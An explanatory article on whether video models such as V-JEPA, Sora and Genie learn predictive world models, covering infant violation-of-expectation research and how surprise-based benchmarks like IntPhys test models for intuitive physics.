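# Do video models learn predictive world models, and how would we tell?

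## What would it mean for a video model to have a world model?

A video model is a neural network trained to fill in missing parts of video clips or to continue clips that stop early. Some video models generate film from a written prompt, some recognise actions in recordings, and a few already help robots choose their movements. Researchers disagree about whether this training produces knowledge of how physical events unfold or knowledge of what footage usually looks like. The first kind includes everyday expectations, known as intuitive physics, that objects persist, fall when nothing supports them and do not pass through each other. Most of the time, both kinds of knowledge lead to the same predictions.

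Suppose a ball rolls across a table at 30 centimetres a second and passes behind a screen 60 centimetres wide. The front of the ball should emerge at the far side two seconds after it disappears. While the ball is fully hidden, every frame shows only the table and the screen, so a system cannot work out from those frames alone when the ball will return. To get the timing right, it must retain from earlier frames that there is a ball, which way it was going and how fast. It also needs some general knowledge about balls, such as that they keep their shape and don't stop without a cause. If the clip began with someone putting a brick in the ball's path behind the screen, the system should predict that the ball will not emerge at the far side.

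### State, action and observation

The idea of a world model is older than AI. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting, as Quanta Magazine recounts. Fortune (2026) traces many of today's projects to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a program practised a video game inside its own learned model of the game.

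The usual formal version comes from control theory and from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by reward. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes each moment t by a state sₜ, an observation oₜ and an action aₜ. Without the term that Zhu adds for the particular environment, two lines are enough:

sₜ₊₁ ~ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

oₜ ~ p(oₜ | sₜ)

The first line gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. The second gives the probability of each possible observation, given the state. For the ball, the state includes its position and speed and the brick behind the screen. The observation is the video frame, and the action might be a push or no push. A predictive world model is an internal model that represents the state of a scene and predicts how it will change, including in response to actions. The network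 never receives the state, so it has to infer it from the frames so far. It needs more than one frame because a still picture does not show speed.

A model of likely footage needs only one line:

p(oₜ₊₁ | o₀, …, oₜ)

A next-frame predictor models the probability of the next frame given all the frames so far, with no variable for state or action. Zhu points out that such a predictor averages over whatever people did in the training data. Suppose that in half of the clips a child reaches behind the screen and takes the ball. The model should then predict a 50% chance that the ball reappears. That is correct as a forecast of footage, but it doesn't show what the ball does when nobody touches it.

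A network that learns only from frames may still compute position and speed internally, because they help it predict the frames, but its design does not force it to. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, call most current video generators "stateless", meaning that they keep no separate, regularly updated record of the scene and use the stored frames instead. As long as the model keeps the frames from before the ball disappeared, the ball's speed is still available in them, but the network need not use that information to compute where the ball is now.

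The disagreement is partly about definitions. The survey *World Models* (2026) finds no generally accepted definition and proposes separating predictive world models, which forecast the states that result from actions and support decisions, from "generative world simulators", which produce realistic footage but may offer no control over it. Another survey, *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), excludes models that only generate plausible future video. Zhu's definition is broader and includes any learned representation that captures an environment's structure, state or dynamics. Almost every video model meets that definition, so calling one a world model in this sense tells us very little about what it can predict.

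### What each kind of model learns to predict

The V-JEPA models, which Meta developed, use latent prediction: they predict a learned representation of the missing video instead of its pixels. (JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture.) Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, cut each clip into small blocks, two frames deep and 16 by 16 pixels across, and remove some of them. One network, the encoder, turns the remaining blocks into lists of numbers. A second network, the predictor, takes these together with the positions of the gaps and estimates what the encoder would have produced for the missing blocks. Training reduces the difference

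‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

where x is the clip with gaps, y the full clip, E the encoder, P the predictor and Δ the positions of the gaps. Ē is a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and it is there to prevent a cheat. An encoder that gave the same output for every scene would make prediction perfect and the representation worthless. V-JEPA 2 learned in this way from over a million hours of internet video. Ask it about the ball and it returns numbers, not a picture.

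VideoMAE also fills gaps, but it predicts the missing pixels themselves, which makes it a natural comparison for V-JEPA. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) compared V-JEPA with VideoMAE's successor, VideoMAEv2. They acknowledge that this does not perfectly isolate the effect of the prediction target, because the training data also differed.

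Next-token models treat video much as language models treat text. A separate network converts the clip into a sequence of codes from a fixed vocabulary, and the model learns to predict each code from those before it. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict1 family includes models of this type. To produce a longer video, the model feeds its own output back in. This creates a rollout, a sequence of predictions in which each step builds on the one before, so mistakes in one step carry over into later ones.

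Most well-known video generators, including OpenAI's Sora (*Video generation models as world simulators*, 2024), are video diffusion models, which produce video by removing noise step by step. In training, one network compresses the video, the trainers add noise to the compressed version, and the main network learns to recover the clean version, guided by a text caption. Many generators work on all the frames together, so later frames can influence earlier ones. They generate the frame where the ball goes in and the frame where it comes out at the same time, which is not quite prediction in the ordinary sense. The compressed video is called a "latent", as V-JEPA's representations are, and this causes confusion. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) groups diffusion models with those that predict frames, because the compressed video is meant to be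 turned back into video, whereas V-JEPA's representations never need to be.

Action-conditioned models predict what follows from the present scene and a given action. They can predict either representations or images. Assran and colleagues froze the V-JEPA 2 encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the representation of the next frame from past frames and the arm's position and movements. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 predicts images. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025, *Genie 3*) describe it as generating an explorable scene frame by frame in response to a user's controls.

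Language models that accept video, such as Google's Gemini models, differ from the other video models. Garrido and colleagues note that those in their study were trained to predict text, not video. Such a model can predict in words that the ball will come out after two seconds, but this prediction may come from the clip or from the enormous amount of writing about balls.

### Six claims about one ball

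When somebody reports that a video model "understands physics", the report usually rests on one of six claims.

1. The model tells possible events from impossible ones. Its prediction error is larger for a clip in which the ball vanishes behind the screen than for a twin clip in which it comes out. (Psychologists compare infants' looking times in much the same way.)
2. It keeps the state of hidden objects. During the two seconds behind the screen, the network represents where the ball is.
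3. Researchers can read physical facts from its internal states. A probe, a small classifier trained on the frozen network's internal activity, recovers the ball's speed.
4. Those facts drive its output. If a researcher changes the internal value for speed, the predicted ball comes out sooner or later to match.
5. It is right about interventions. It predicts what happens if a hand stops the ball, or if someone adds the brick.
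6. It predicts well enough to plan. A robot can use the predictions to choose a push that leaves the ball at rest behind the screen.

The claims become more useful as the list goes on, and also harder to establish. None of them guarantees the next.

A model can detect that the ball has vanished without having tracked it behind the screen. When the screen lifts to show an empty table, the earlier frames are still in the model's memory, and footage with a ball in it rarely changes to footage without one. That mismatch is enough to raise the prediction error. The model doesn't need to represent the ball's position while it is hidden, and might be unable to predict when it should reappear.

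Tracking a ball as it rolls behind a screen takes little more than its position and speed. If a steel ball and a painted wooden one roll at the same speed, a network could track both perfectly without representing their weight. A probe for weight would then find nothing, and the network would have no basis for predicting which ball would knock over a heavy domino on the far side. A probe can also miss information that the network does contain, if it is encoded in a form too complex for a simple classifier to decode.

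Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not use the information the probe finds. Any sequence of frames that shows the ball moving contains information about its speed, so a network may retain some trace of that speed without using it to produce its output. For example, in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) report that they could tell from the internal states of video diffusion models whether a clip was physically plausible, even though the videos that such models generate can break the same physical laws.

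Interventions raise a different problem because footage records what people chose to do. In home videos, people lunge for a ball mostly when it is about to roll off the table, and they often miss. A network could learn from this to associate a reaching hand with a falling ball, even if it otherwise uses the ball's speed and position correctly. The association would help it predict ordinary clips, but it would mislead a robot relying on those predictions, because the network would expect the ball to fall even when the robot reaches out early enough to stop it.

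Planning requires many correct predictions in a row. If a model overestimates how far each push moves an object by one centimetre, its prediction will be off by 20 centimetres after twenty pushes. Searching for a plan makes this worse, because a planner compares many sequences of actions and picks the one with the best forecast, and some forecasts look good only because they are wrong.

However, success at the top of the list does not prove success at everything below it. For example, a robot that pushes visible blocks around an open table may plan well with a model that loses track of anything behind a screen.

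### The dispute

The case for video generators as future world simulators rests on what they produce. In its February 2024 report on Sora, OpenAI called the scaling of video generation "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". Sora's people and objects could persist while out of view, and a man who ate a burger could leave bite marks in it. OpenAI credited these abilities to scale alone, since nobody had programmed in a notion of objects or three-dimensional space. Footage is so varied that a network trained to match it may do best by representing the things that cause it. But the evidence in the report was a selection of clips, and OpenAI said that Sora kept track of things "often, though not always", got shattering glass wrong and sometimes made objects appear from nowhere.

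Google DeepMind makes a similar case today. Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote in 2025 that the company's Veo generators "exhibit a deep understanding of intuitive physics". The company announced its newest interactive model, Genie 4, in October 2026 (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*). Google DeepMind's page, *Genie 4*, describes the model as a step "towards world simulation" that produces plausible chains of cause and effect. It also says that object permanence, the persistence of things out of sight, "can shift or drift over time", in sessions that last about a minute. Keeping track of the hidden ball was therefore still a known weakness more than two years after Sora, although Genie 4 has a harder job because it must respond to a user as it goes and cannot compose the whole clip at once.

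Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that prediction has to happen in an abstract space. The V-JEPA 2 paper, which he co-authored, makes the argument against predicting pixels. No one can predict the exact position of every blade of grass in a field, so a model that has to try uses capacity on detail that doesn't matter. A model that predicts representations can keep track of a ball's path and ignore the grass. LeCun left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI, with a reported $1 billion in initial funding, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. His public criticism is mostly of language models, which he called "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" in a lecture quoted by Fortune.

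Some experiments support LeCun's position. Garrido and colleagues, including LeCun, found that V-JEPA separated possible from impossible events better than a pixel predictor and two language models did, though they noted that this did not show the other approaches to be incapable of it. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites a probing study that attributes the information about actions in a video model's internal states to prediction rather than reconstruction. The weak point is that training determines what the model ignores. Zhu warns that a learned representation may keep whatever is easy to predict and discard what a planner needs. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) likewise argues that better prediction of representations does not prove that they preserve the distinctions that matter for reaching a goal. For example, a representation might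 omit a small brick behind a large screen. It is also unclear whether an abstract target is necessary. In the study by Esmati and colleagues, physical plausibility was on average easier to read from the diffusion models than from V-JEPA 2.

Others think video models only match patterns. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* gives the example of a generated video in which a dog runs behind a love seat and its collar disappears. On this view, the generator picks what looks most plausible next and doesn't maintain an up-to-date model of the scene. Realistic output is weak evidence against this view because, as Esmati and colleagues observe, realism requires only that movements resemble those in the training data. They cite two evaluations in which video diffusion models, even at larger scale, failed to extend basic mechanics beyond the training data and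 imitated the nearest familiar example. Given a ball faster than any in its training clips, such a model would show it emerging from behind the screen too late. Wang and colleagues raise a further doubt about text prompts, asking whether a generated apple falls because the model understands the scene or because the prompt described it falling.

These positions are partly compatible, since a network could have a good model of rolling balls and none of breaking glass. Their supporters also cite different evidence, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointing to finished video, LeCun's collaborators to prediction error and robot planning, and the sceptics to failures on unfamiliar cases. They disagree most about whether more data and larger models will eliminate those failures. Out-of-distribution tests, which use cases that differ systematically from the training data, address this question most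 directly. One such test could show a ball moving at a speed that no training clip contains, with a brick behind the screen.

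## How do psychologists find out what infants expect of objects?

Psychologists have run a test similar to the brick test on infants. In a 1992 experiment that Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe, infants aged two and a half months watched a ball roll down a ramp and pass behind a screen, heading for a wall. When the screen came up, the ball was either resting against the near side of the wall or lying beyond it, as though it had gone through. The infants looked longer when the ball was beyond the wall.

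Psychologists call this method violation of expectation (VOE). They compare infants' responses to a possible event and a matched impossible one, and infer an expectation from the difference. The expectation here is solidity, meaning that objects do not pass through one another. AI researchers later adapted the method for video models and inherited some of the old arguments about what it measures.

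### Why looking replaced reaching

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists judged what infants knew about hidden objects by whether they searched for them. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget observed that if someone covers an attractive toy with a cloth, an infant younger than about nine months does not try to retrieve it, despite being able to lift the cloth and take the toy. Piaget concluded that young infants lack object permanence, meaning that for them an object out of sight no longer exists. Young infants do sometimes look ahead along the path of a moving object that has disappeared, but Piaget thought they were only continuing an eye movement they had already begun.

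Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, favoured a different explanation for the failure to search. The infant has to move the cloth in order to grasp the toy, and by Piaget's own account, infants start to combine actions in this way at about nine months. Until then, an infant could know where the toy was and still fail the test.

Other researchers had already tried tests that needed no searching. In the 1960s and 1970s, for example, the psychologist T. G. R. Bower measured whether infants anticipated the return of an object that had moved behind a screen. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon report in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (2024) that later researchers found flaws in Bower's procedures or failed to reproduce his results. Bower also reported that seven-week-olds respond differently when an object slides out of view and when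 it dissolves or implodes. Baillargeon and her co-authors pointed out that infants see things go behind other things every day and rarely, if ever, see anything implode. The infants might be reacting to an unfamiliar kind of disappearance without having any belief about where the object is, and sceptics raise much the same doubt about video models.

Habituation lets researchers test infants without requiring them to reach for anything. A researcher shows an infant the same thing repeatedly until the infant's looking time drops to a set level, then alternates it with something new. On its own, longer looking at the new thing shows only that the infant can tell the two apart. Baillargeon and her co-authors used habituation to make the possible event more novel than the impossible one, so an infant who cared only about novelty would look longer at the possible event.

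### The rotating screen

Each infant sat on a parent's lap in front of a small stage with a wooden screen hinged to its floor like a drawbridge. In the habituation event, the screen rotated 180 degrees, from lying flat to lying flat on the far side, and then back. A trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds in a row. The trials continued until the infant's looking time over three consecutive trials was at most half that of the first three, which took about seven trials on average.

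Then the experimenters put a yellow box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped when it reached the box at 120 degrees and came back. In the impossible event, the screen rotated the full 180 degrees, through the space where the box stood, and came back to reveal the box intact. The experimenters used a one-way mirror and an identical second stage without a box. They switched the lights when the screen reached 120 degrees, which replaced the infant's view of one stage with a reflection of the other. The box was out of sight for about ten of the twelve seconds.

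An infant who forgot the box once it disappeared should look longer at the possible event, because its shorter rotation is new and the rotation in the impossible event is familiar. An infant who remembered the box and expected it to block the screen should look longer at the impossible event. The 21 infants, who were about five and a half months old, looked longer at the impossible event in all three pairs of test trials. The observers who timed their looking could not see the stage and did not know the order of events.

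To check whether infants just enjoy a bigger movement, the researchers showed both rotations to 22 other infants with the box standing to one side, where the screen could not hit it. These infants had no overall preference, although those who saw the 180-degree rotation first looked longer at it in the first pair of trials. But they may have been staring at the box and ignoring the screen, so a follow-up, *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987), removed the box from the control condition. The table gives the average looking times from that paper, in seconds.

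| Infants | Full 180-degree rotation | Shorter rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 4½ months, box in the way | 29.2 | 17.7 |
| 4½ months, no box | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 3½ months, box in the way, fast habituators | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| 3½ months, box in the way, slow habituators | 23.5 | 27.7 |
| 3½ months, repeat with a toy, fast habituators | 22.0 | 14.2 |
| 3½ months, repeat with a toy, slow habituators | 23.2 | 26.4 |

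The result at four and a half months is clear, but the younger infants as a group showed no reliable difference in looking time. Baillargeon then noticed that those who had habituated within six or seven trials did look longer at the impossible event, while the slower ones did not. Dividing a sample after seeing the data can make chance differences look like a pattern, so Baillargeon repeated the experiment on 24 new infants, with a Mr. Potato Head in place of the box and the same cutoff, and found the same pattern. Even so, the well-known claim that infants have object permanence at three and a half months is based on 21 of the 44 infants who saw the impossible event at that age.

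### Controls that change what the infant knows

Moving or removing the box changes how the scene looks as well as whether the event is possible. Later experimenters found controls that keep the test events the same and change only what infants see beforehand. Margoni and her colleagues describe two of these controls in their review.

In the first, infants aged 11 months saw a cylinder roll down a ramp and hit a toy bug on wheels. They had already handled a small, a medium and a large cylinder and felt their different weights. In the trials before the test, the medium cylinder pushed the bug halfway along its track. Then half of the infants saw the small cylinder knock the bug to the end of the track, and half saw the large cylinder do the same. Those who saw the small cylinder looked longer. But when the medium cylinder had already sent the bug to the end in the earlier trials, the difference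 disappeared, because the infants had no reason to think that any of the cylinders couldn't do it.

To respond as they did, the infants apparently had to relate a cylinder's size to how far it could push something. Novelty alone does not easily explain their responses, because the bug's long trip was equally new to both groups, and both the small and the large cylinder differed from the medium one.

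The second control gives infants a hint about how the trick works. At five and a half months, infants watched a toy rabbit pass behind a screen with a window in its upper half. The rabbit was either short enough to stay hidden below the window or tall enough to appear in it. Neither rabbit appeared, and infants looked longer when the rabbit was tall. Other infants first saw two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen. They then looked equally long at the short-rabbit and tall-rabbit events, as if they had worked out that one rabbit went in and a different one came out. If the first group had looked longer only because of how the tall-rabbit event looked, the second group should have done so too.

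Some experiments skip habituation. In one, four-and-a-half-month-old infants looked longer at a box that stayed in midair after a hand let go of it than at one that stayed on a platform. They showed no such preference when the hand kept holding the box. The researchers had shown them nothing beforehand, so the infants can't have been comparing the event with an earlier one from the experiment, but they could have been comparing it with everyday life, in which unsupported boxes fall.

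### How large is the effect?

Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, combined 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged three to twelve months. Some tested expectations about objects, and others tested expectations about agents, such as that a person will take an efficient route to a goal. For each study, the researchers calculated two differences in looking time:

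VOE effect = first unexpected event − first expected event

novelty effect = first expected event − last habituation trial

The second difference works because the expected event also contains something new to look at, such as a different path, without being surprising. (Some of the studies used a fixed number of opening trials instead of full habituation.)

On average, infants looked 2.1 seconds longer at impossible or unlikely events than at expected ones, or about 1.25 times as long. The standardized effect size was 0.29, compared with 0.24 for infants' tendency to look longer at new sights, which few psychologists dispute. The two effects were similar in size and did not differ reliably.

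The two effects also had different predictors. Novelty effects were larger in studies that fully habituated infants, and in infants who habituated quickly, but neither factor predicted the size of the VOE effect. VOE effects were smaller in studies of older infants, while age did not predict the novelty effect. The age result is hard to interpret because researchers may give younger infants simpler tests. Still, these differences suggest that longer looking at impossible events is not just another response to novelty, since the same factors should then influence both effects. Kunin and colleagues conclude that computational accounts of the infant mind should model the two signals separately. A video model's overall prediction error could easily mix them.

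The evidence on publication bias is mixed. One test found that small, imprecise studies tended to report larger VOE effects, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. A second test, which looks for a surplus of statistically significant results, found no sign of bias. Correcting for possible bias reduced the estimate to 0.17 by one method and 0.23 by another.

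An effect of 0.29 is hard to detect in a single study. If infants' looking times at the two events correlate at 0.5, a moderate value, only about six infants in ten would look longer at the unexpected event. Under the same assumption, a study with 25 infants, the average in the analysis, would find a statistically significant effect a little less than three times in ten. Researchers would need about 95 infants to find it eight times in ten. Real studies may do somewhat better, because many average over several test trials, while Kunin and colleagues counted only the first of each kind.

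One failed replication with 20 infants is therefore weak evidence that infants lack the expectation, and one success with 12 infants is likely to exaggerate the effect. In Baillargeon's study, the infants aged four and a half months looked 65% longer at the impossible event. The average in the meta-analysis was 25%, though its main sample includes neither of the rotating-screen papers.

Large collaborations can settle such questions better, and they have not always confirmed earlier work. In *ManyBabies 3*, 30 laboratories tested 839 infants to try to replicate a famous 1999 looking-time result, which suggested that infants learn abstract rules from sequences of sounds. They found no significant effect, even though dozens of smaller studies had reproduced or extended the original. *ManyBabies 3* tested rule learning, so it has no direct bearing on solidity or permanence, but it is a reason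 to want a replication of the rotating-screen experiment on the same scale.

### Surprise or familiarity?

Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, challenged the rotating-screen result directly. They began by writing out what could affect an infant's looking time after habituation to the 180-degree rotation:

possible event: L + S + B − P

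impossible event: L − S + B + P

L is the infant's general level of looking. S is the effect of a change in the screen's rotation, B is the effect of the box's arrival, and P is the effect of impossibility. S is positive if the infant prefers a new rotation and negative if the infant prefers the familiar one. Subtracting the first line from the second leaves 2P − 2S.

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman assumed that infants would prefer novelty, which would make S positive and work against their hypothesis. But infants sometimes prefer what is familiar, particularly when they haven't finished taking it in. If S is negative, infants will look longer at the impossible event even if its impossibility makes no difference to them (P is zero).

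To separate the two explanations, Bogartz and colleagues divided 36 infants into three groups and habituated each group to a different event: the screen rotating fully with no block, stopping at a block, or seeming to pass through it. Every infant then saw all three events and a fourth, in which the screen stopped at 120 degrees with no block. Changes in the rotation and in the presence of the block accounted for much of the variation in looking times, while impossibility accounted for essentially none. In the group that repeated the original procedure, infants looked at the possible event for 18.7 seconds and the impossible one for 13.9 seconds. This was the reverse of the original pattern, though the difference was not statistically significant.

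This evidence is a problem for anyone who relies on the rotating screen alone, but it isn't decisive. Only 12 infants repeated the original procedure, and another 12 had watched the impossible event until they lost interest in it before the test began. The behavior of Baillargeon's younger infants is also hard to explain by familiarity. If infants look longer at the impossible event because they haven't finished taking in the rotation, we would expect the slow habituators to look longer, but the fast habituators did.

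### Should psychologists abandon the method?

*Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?* (Paulus, 2022) recommends giving the method up. Researchers who use it infer surprise from longer looking and knowledge from surprise, and Paulus considers both inferences weak. People stare at things out of fear, desire or disgust, and they can be surprised without staring. Paulus also cites a computational model by Gregor Schöner and Esther Thelen that reproduces the rotating-screen results, including puzzling effects of the order of events, using only activation and inhibition and no concept of an object.

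Paulus's other main complaint is about validity. A test of intelligence starts from intelligent behaviour that people can observe in ordinary life. VOE researchers have credited infants with understanding false beliefs and social rank, but infants do not visibly reason about either. In some studies, children several years older failed tasks that required them to search or answer in words. Defenders can always reply that those tasks are too demanding, and Paulus asks how anyone could then prove them wrong.

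Stahl and Kibbe (2022) reply in *Great expectations* that critics view the literature too narrowly. Critics explain one experiment by novelty, another by movement and a third by some detail of the display, but no single explanation of this kind covers all the experiments. Stahl and Kibbe give an example from Kibbe's work on immutability, the expectation that objects keep their shape and other properties. Six-month-old infants looked longer when a doll's face went behind a screen and a ball appeared in its place, or the reverse. When the face was upside down, the visual difference between the face and the ball was just as large, but the effect disappeared.

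Margoni and colleagues accept that researchers have to check for lower-level explanations of each finding. They argue that the explanations proposed so far for particular findings do not account for them, and that checking such explanations often teaches researchers more about what infants expect.

The defenders have the better case on objects. A critic who has another explanation for the rotating screen results must also explain the results with the cylinders, the rabbits and the floating box, preferably with one theory. Paulus is more convincing about social knowledge, where the scenarios are complicated and the conclusions go far beyond the looking times. The point about validity is also weaker for objects, because infants' behaviour does eventually show that they know a covered toy is still there.

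However, looking and searching tests can still give different results at about the same age. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* contrasts two sets of findings. Eight-month-olds look longer when someone retrieves an object from the wrong hiding place. But nine-month-olds who have found an object in one place often search there again after watching someone hide it somewhere else. These infants may know where the object is but fail to stop a habitual reach, or their knowledge may be too weak to guide action.

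### Measures other than looking time

The most persuasive evidence for the method is what infants do after a surprise. Stahl and Kibbe describe experiments in which infants saw a toy car appear to pass through a wall, or an object appear to float, and were then allowed to play. The infants preferred the surprising object to a new one. They tended to bang an object that had seemed to pass through something solid and to drop one that had seemed to float. When the experimenter revealed a hole in the wall that the car could have gone through, they no longer preferred the car. General excitement or a liking for new things would not explain why the infants matched their actions to the kind of violation.

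Brain recordings also give some support. When one of two dolls behind a screen seemed to have vanished, infants looked longer and showed brain activity that researchers associate with detecting errors. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* tested adults with events from infant experiments. According to Kunin and colleagues' summary, the violations produced a response in regions involved in goal-driven attention and in thinking about particular subjects, such as objects or people, but not in the brain's early visual areas. Adults therefore respond to more than the events' visual oddness, though infants' brains may handle the events differently.

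Other measures suggest that looking time can miss differences that infants notice. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, habituated six-month-olds to an object and then either showed them a new one or secretly switched the object for another. Looking time rose equally in both cases, but the infants looked towards other people more after the secret switch, so they did tell the two situations apart.

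Pupils widen with surprise, but measuring them has produced the least encouraging results. Jackson and Sirois (2009), in *Infant cognition*, recommended using pupil measurements in experiments that vary novelty and impossibility independently. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm* (2020) reports a test of this type, in which a screen opened to reveal the same empty space whether or not infants had seen an object there before. The pupils of 18-month-olds responded to the object's unexpected disappearance, but those of 10-month-olds did not. *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* (2025) reports no clear general effect across violations of solidity, cohesion, number and action in 21 infants aged nine to ten months. The study could have missed a small effect with so few infants, but the pupil evidence does not yet confirm what looking times suggest about the first year.

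### Innate or learned?

Elizabeth Spelke, who helped create the rotating-screen test, proposed that infants are born with a conception of objects as bounded things that hold together, and that exist continuously and move on unbroken paths (the expectation of continuity). The core-knowledge hypothesis is that a few basic expectations about objects are innate and later learning builds on them.

Baillargeon's 1987 paper considers a second possibility, that infants start with a learning mechanism that lets them learn object permanence from a few observations. Long before they can reach accurately, infants wave their arms, and they might notice their own hands covering and uncovering things. Baillargeon concluded that the experiments could not decide between the two explanations. They did rule out any explanation that depends on abilities that appear after the third month, including Piaget's.

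Younger infants have had less time to learn, but even at two and a half months they have had many hours to watch things move. Margoni and colleagues say that a VOE result typically reveals little about how infants acquired an expectation. The method can detect an expectation of solidity at a certain age whether it was present at birth or developed the week before.

Video models offer a different kind of evidence because their designers know what they built into the models and what footage they trained them on. If a network with no built-in notion of objects learned to predict that solid objects don't pass through each other, that would show that this can be learned from footage alone, though not that infants learn it that way. An infant of three and a half months has been awake for something like a thousand hours, and V-JEPA 2's training footage is roughly a thousand times as long.

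## How is the infant test given to a video model?

A video model does not look at one clip for longer than another, so researchers need a substitute for looking time, and most use the model's prediction error. *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology* (2018) introduced the violation-of-expectation method as a test for AI systems, partly because the psychologists' idea of surprise is easy to turn into a number that a model can produce. At about the same time, Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018) built a benchmark (a standard set of test videos) on the same principle in *IntPhys 2019*.

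### From two videos to one number

Researchers start with a matched pair of videos, which are alike except that one contains a physically impossible event. They usually render both with a game engine, which can delete a ball while it is behind a screen without leaving a trace. In one such pair, the ball rolls behind the screen in both videos but comes out in only one.

The researchers feed the model the first few frames of one video, called the context. The model predicts a representation of the frames that come next, and the researchers measure how far this is from the representation of the frames that actually follow. They move the window along by a frame or two and repeat the process until the video ends. For a single window w, the surprise is

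S(w) = ‖P(E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

where x is the context, y the frames that follow, and E, P and Ē are V-JEPA's encoder, its predictor and the copy of the encoder, as in training. The formula is nearly the same as the training error, except that the missing part is now the future. A pixel predictor such as VideoMAEv2 fits the formula too, with the actual pixels of y in place of Ē(y).

Averaging S(w) over all the windows gives the video's surprise score, S. The researchers repeat this for the other video and subtract:

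D = S(impossible) − S(possible)

*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) counts a positive D as a correct answer in its version of the test. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive D, and guessing gives 50%.

Subtracting scores within matched pairs is necessary because most of a surprise score has nothing to do with whether the video is physically possible. When Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on object permanence, its average score was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones, and scores within each group varied by more than this difference. Within matched pairs, the average difference was only 0.008, but it was consistent enough to rule out chance.

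*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) states the method's assumption that if a model's predictions capture real physical principles, possible videos should produce less surprise than impossible ones. Researchers use the test to infer the converse, that a model has captured those principles if possible videos produce less surprise, but the lower surprise might have another cause. For example, a teleporting object also departs from the low-level visual patterns of natural video, as Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod point out in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*.

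### Sets of four videos

A model can pass a single pair for the wrong reason. For example, a model that predicts any empty table less accurately than a table with a ball on it would give the right answer whenever the ball vanishes. To prevent this, Riochet and colleagues made their videos in sets of four. Each video begins with one or two objects, a screen then hides the scene, and the video ends with one or two objects. The video is possible if the number of objects stays the same and impossible if it changes. Together, the two possible videos contain exactly the same frames as the two impossible ones, so no single frame can show whether a video is possible.

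*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a newer benchmark that keeps this design. In one scene, which resembles the brick test, a silver ball rolls down a path, and in half of the videos there is a brick in the way. The ball should hit the brick and change course, or keep going if the path is clear. The table shows invented scores for a model that has learned nothing about bricks and predicts balls more easily when they keep going.

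| Setting | Outcome | Possible? | Surprise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear path | Ball keeps going | Yes | 0.3 |
| Clear path | Ball changes course | No | 0.5 |
| Brick in the way | Ball changes course | Yes | 0.5 |
| Brick in the way | Ball keeps going | No | 0.3 |

D is 0.2 when the path is clear, which makes the answer correct, and −0.2 when the brick is there, which makes it wrong. Any fixed preference for one outcome raises D in one setting and lowers it by the same amount in the other, so a model with only that preference scores 50%.

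To do better, a model has to relate the outcome to the setting. But in the videos with one or two objects, it could do so by comparing the number of objects at the start and end, without tracking anything in between. Riochet and colleagues therefore included videos with two violations that cancel out. An object disappears behind one screen and is back after the next, so the number of objects is the same at the start and end, and the violations are visible only in the middle.

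### Average or maximum?

A video's score can be the average of its windows' scores or the score of its most surprising window. Here are invented errors for six windows of the two ball videos.

| Video | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible: the ball comes out | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Impossible: it never comes out | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

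In the possible video, the model makes one large error because it slightly misjudges when the ball will emerge. In the impossible video, it makes three moderate errors because it keeps predicting a ball that isn't there. The model passes if D is calculated from the mean error (D = 0.05) but fails if D is calculated from the maximum (D = −0.10). When a violation lasts for a single frame, the model can instead fail by the mean and pass by the maximum, because averaging over a long video dilutes the error.

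Garrido and colleagues found that the average error works better for comparing matched videos and the maximum error for judging videos one at a time. But the maximum can upset the balance of a four-video set. For example, a model might have an error of 0.3 on every frame with one object and 0.5 on every frame with two. The maximum is then 0.3 for the video that starts and ends with one object and 0.5 for the other three. The impossible videos add up to 1.0 and the possible ones to 0.8, so the model passes without relating any frame to another. Averages give 0.8 for both pairs if the two halves of each video have equal weight. Riochet and colleagues scored their own models by the worst frame and added up the scores within each set, so their measure could in principle have had this problem, although those models were at chance on hidden events.

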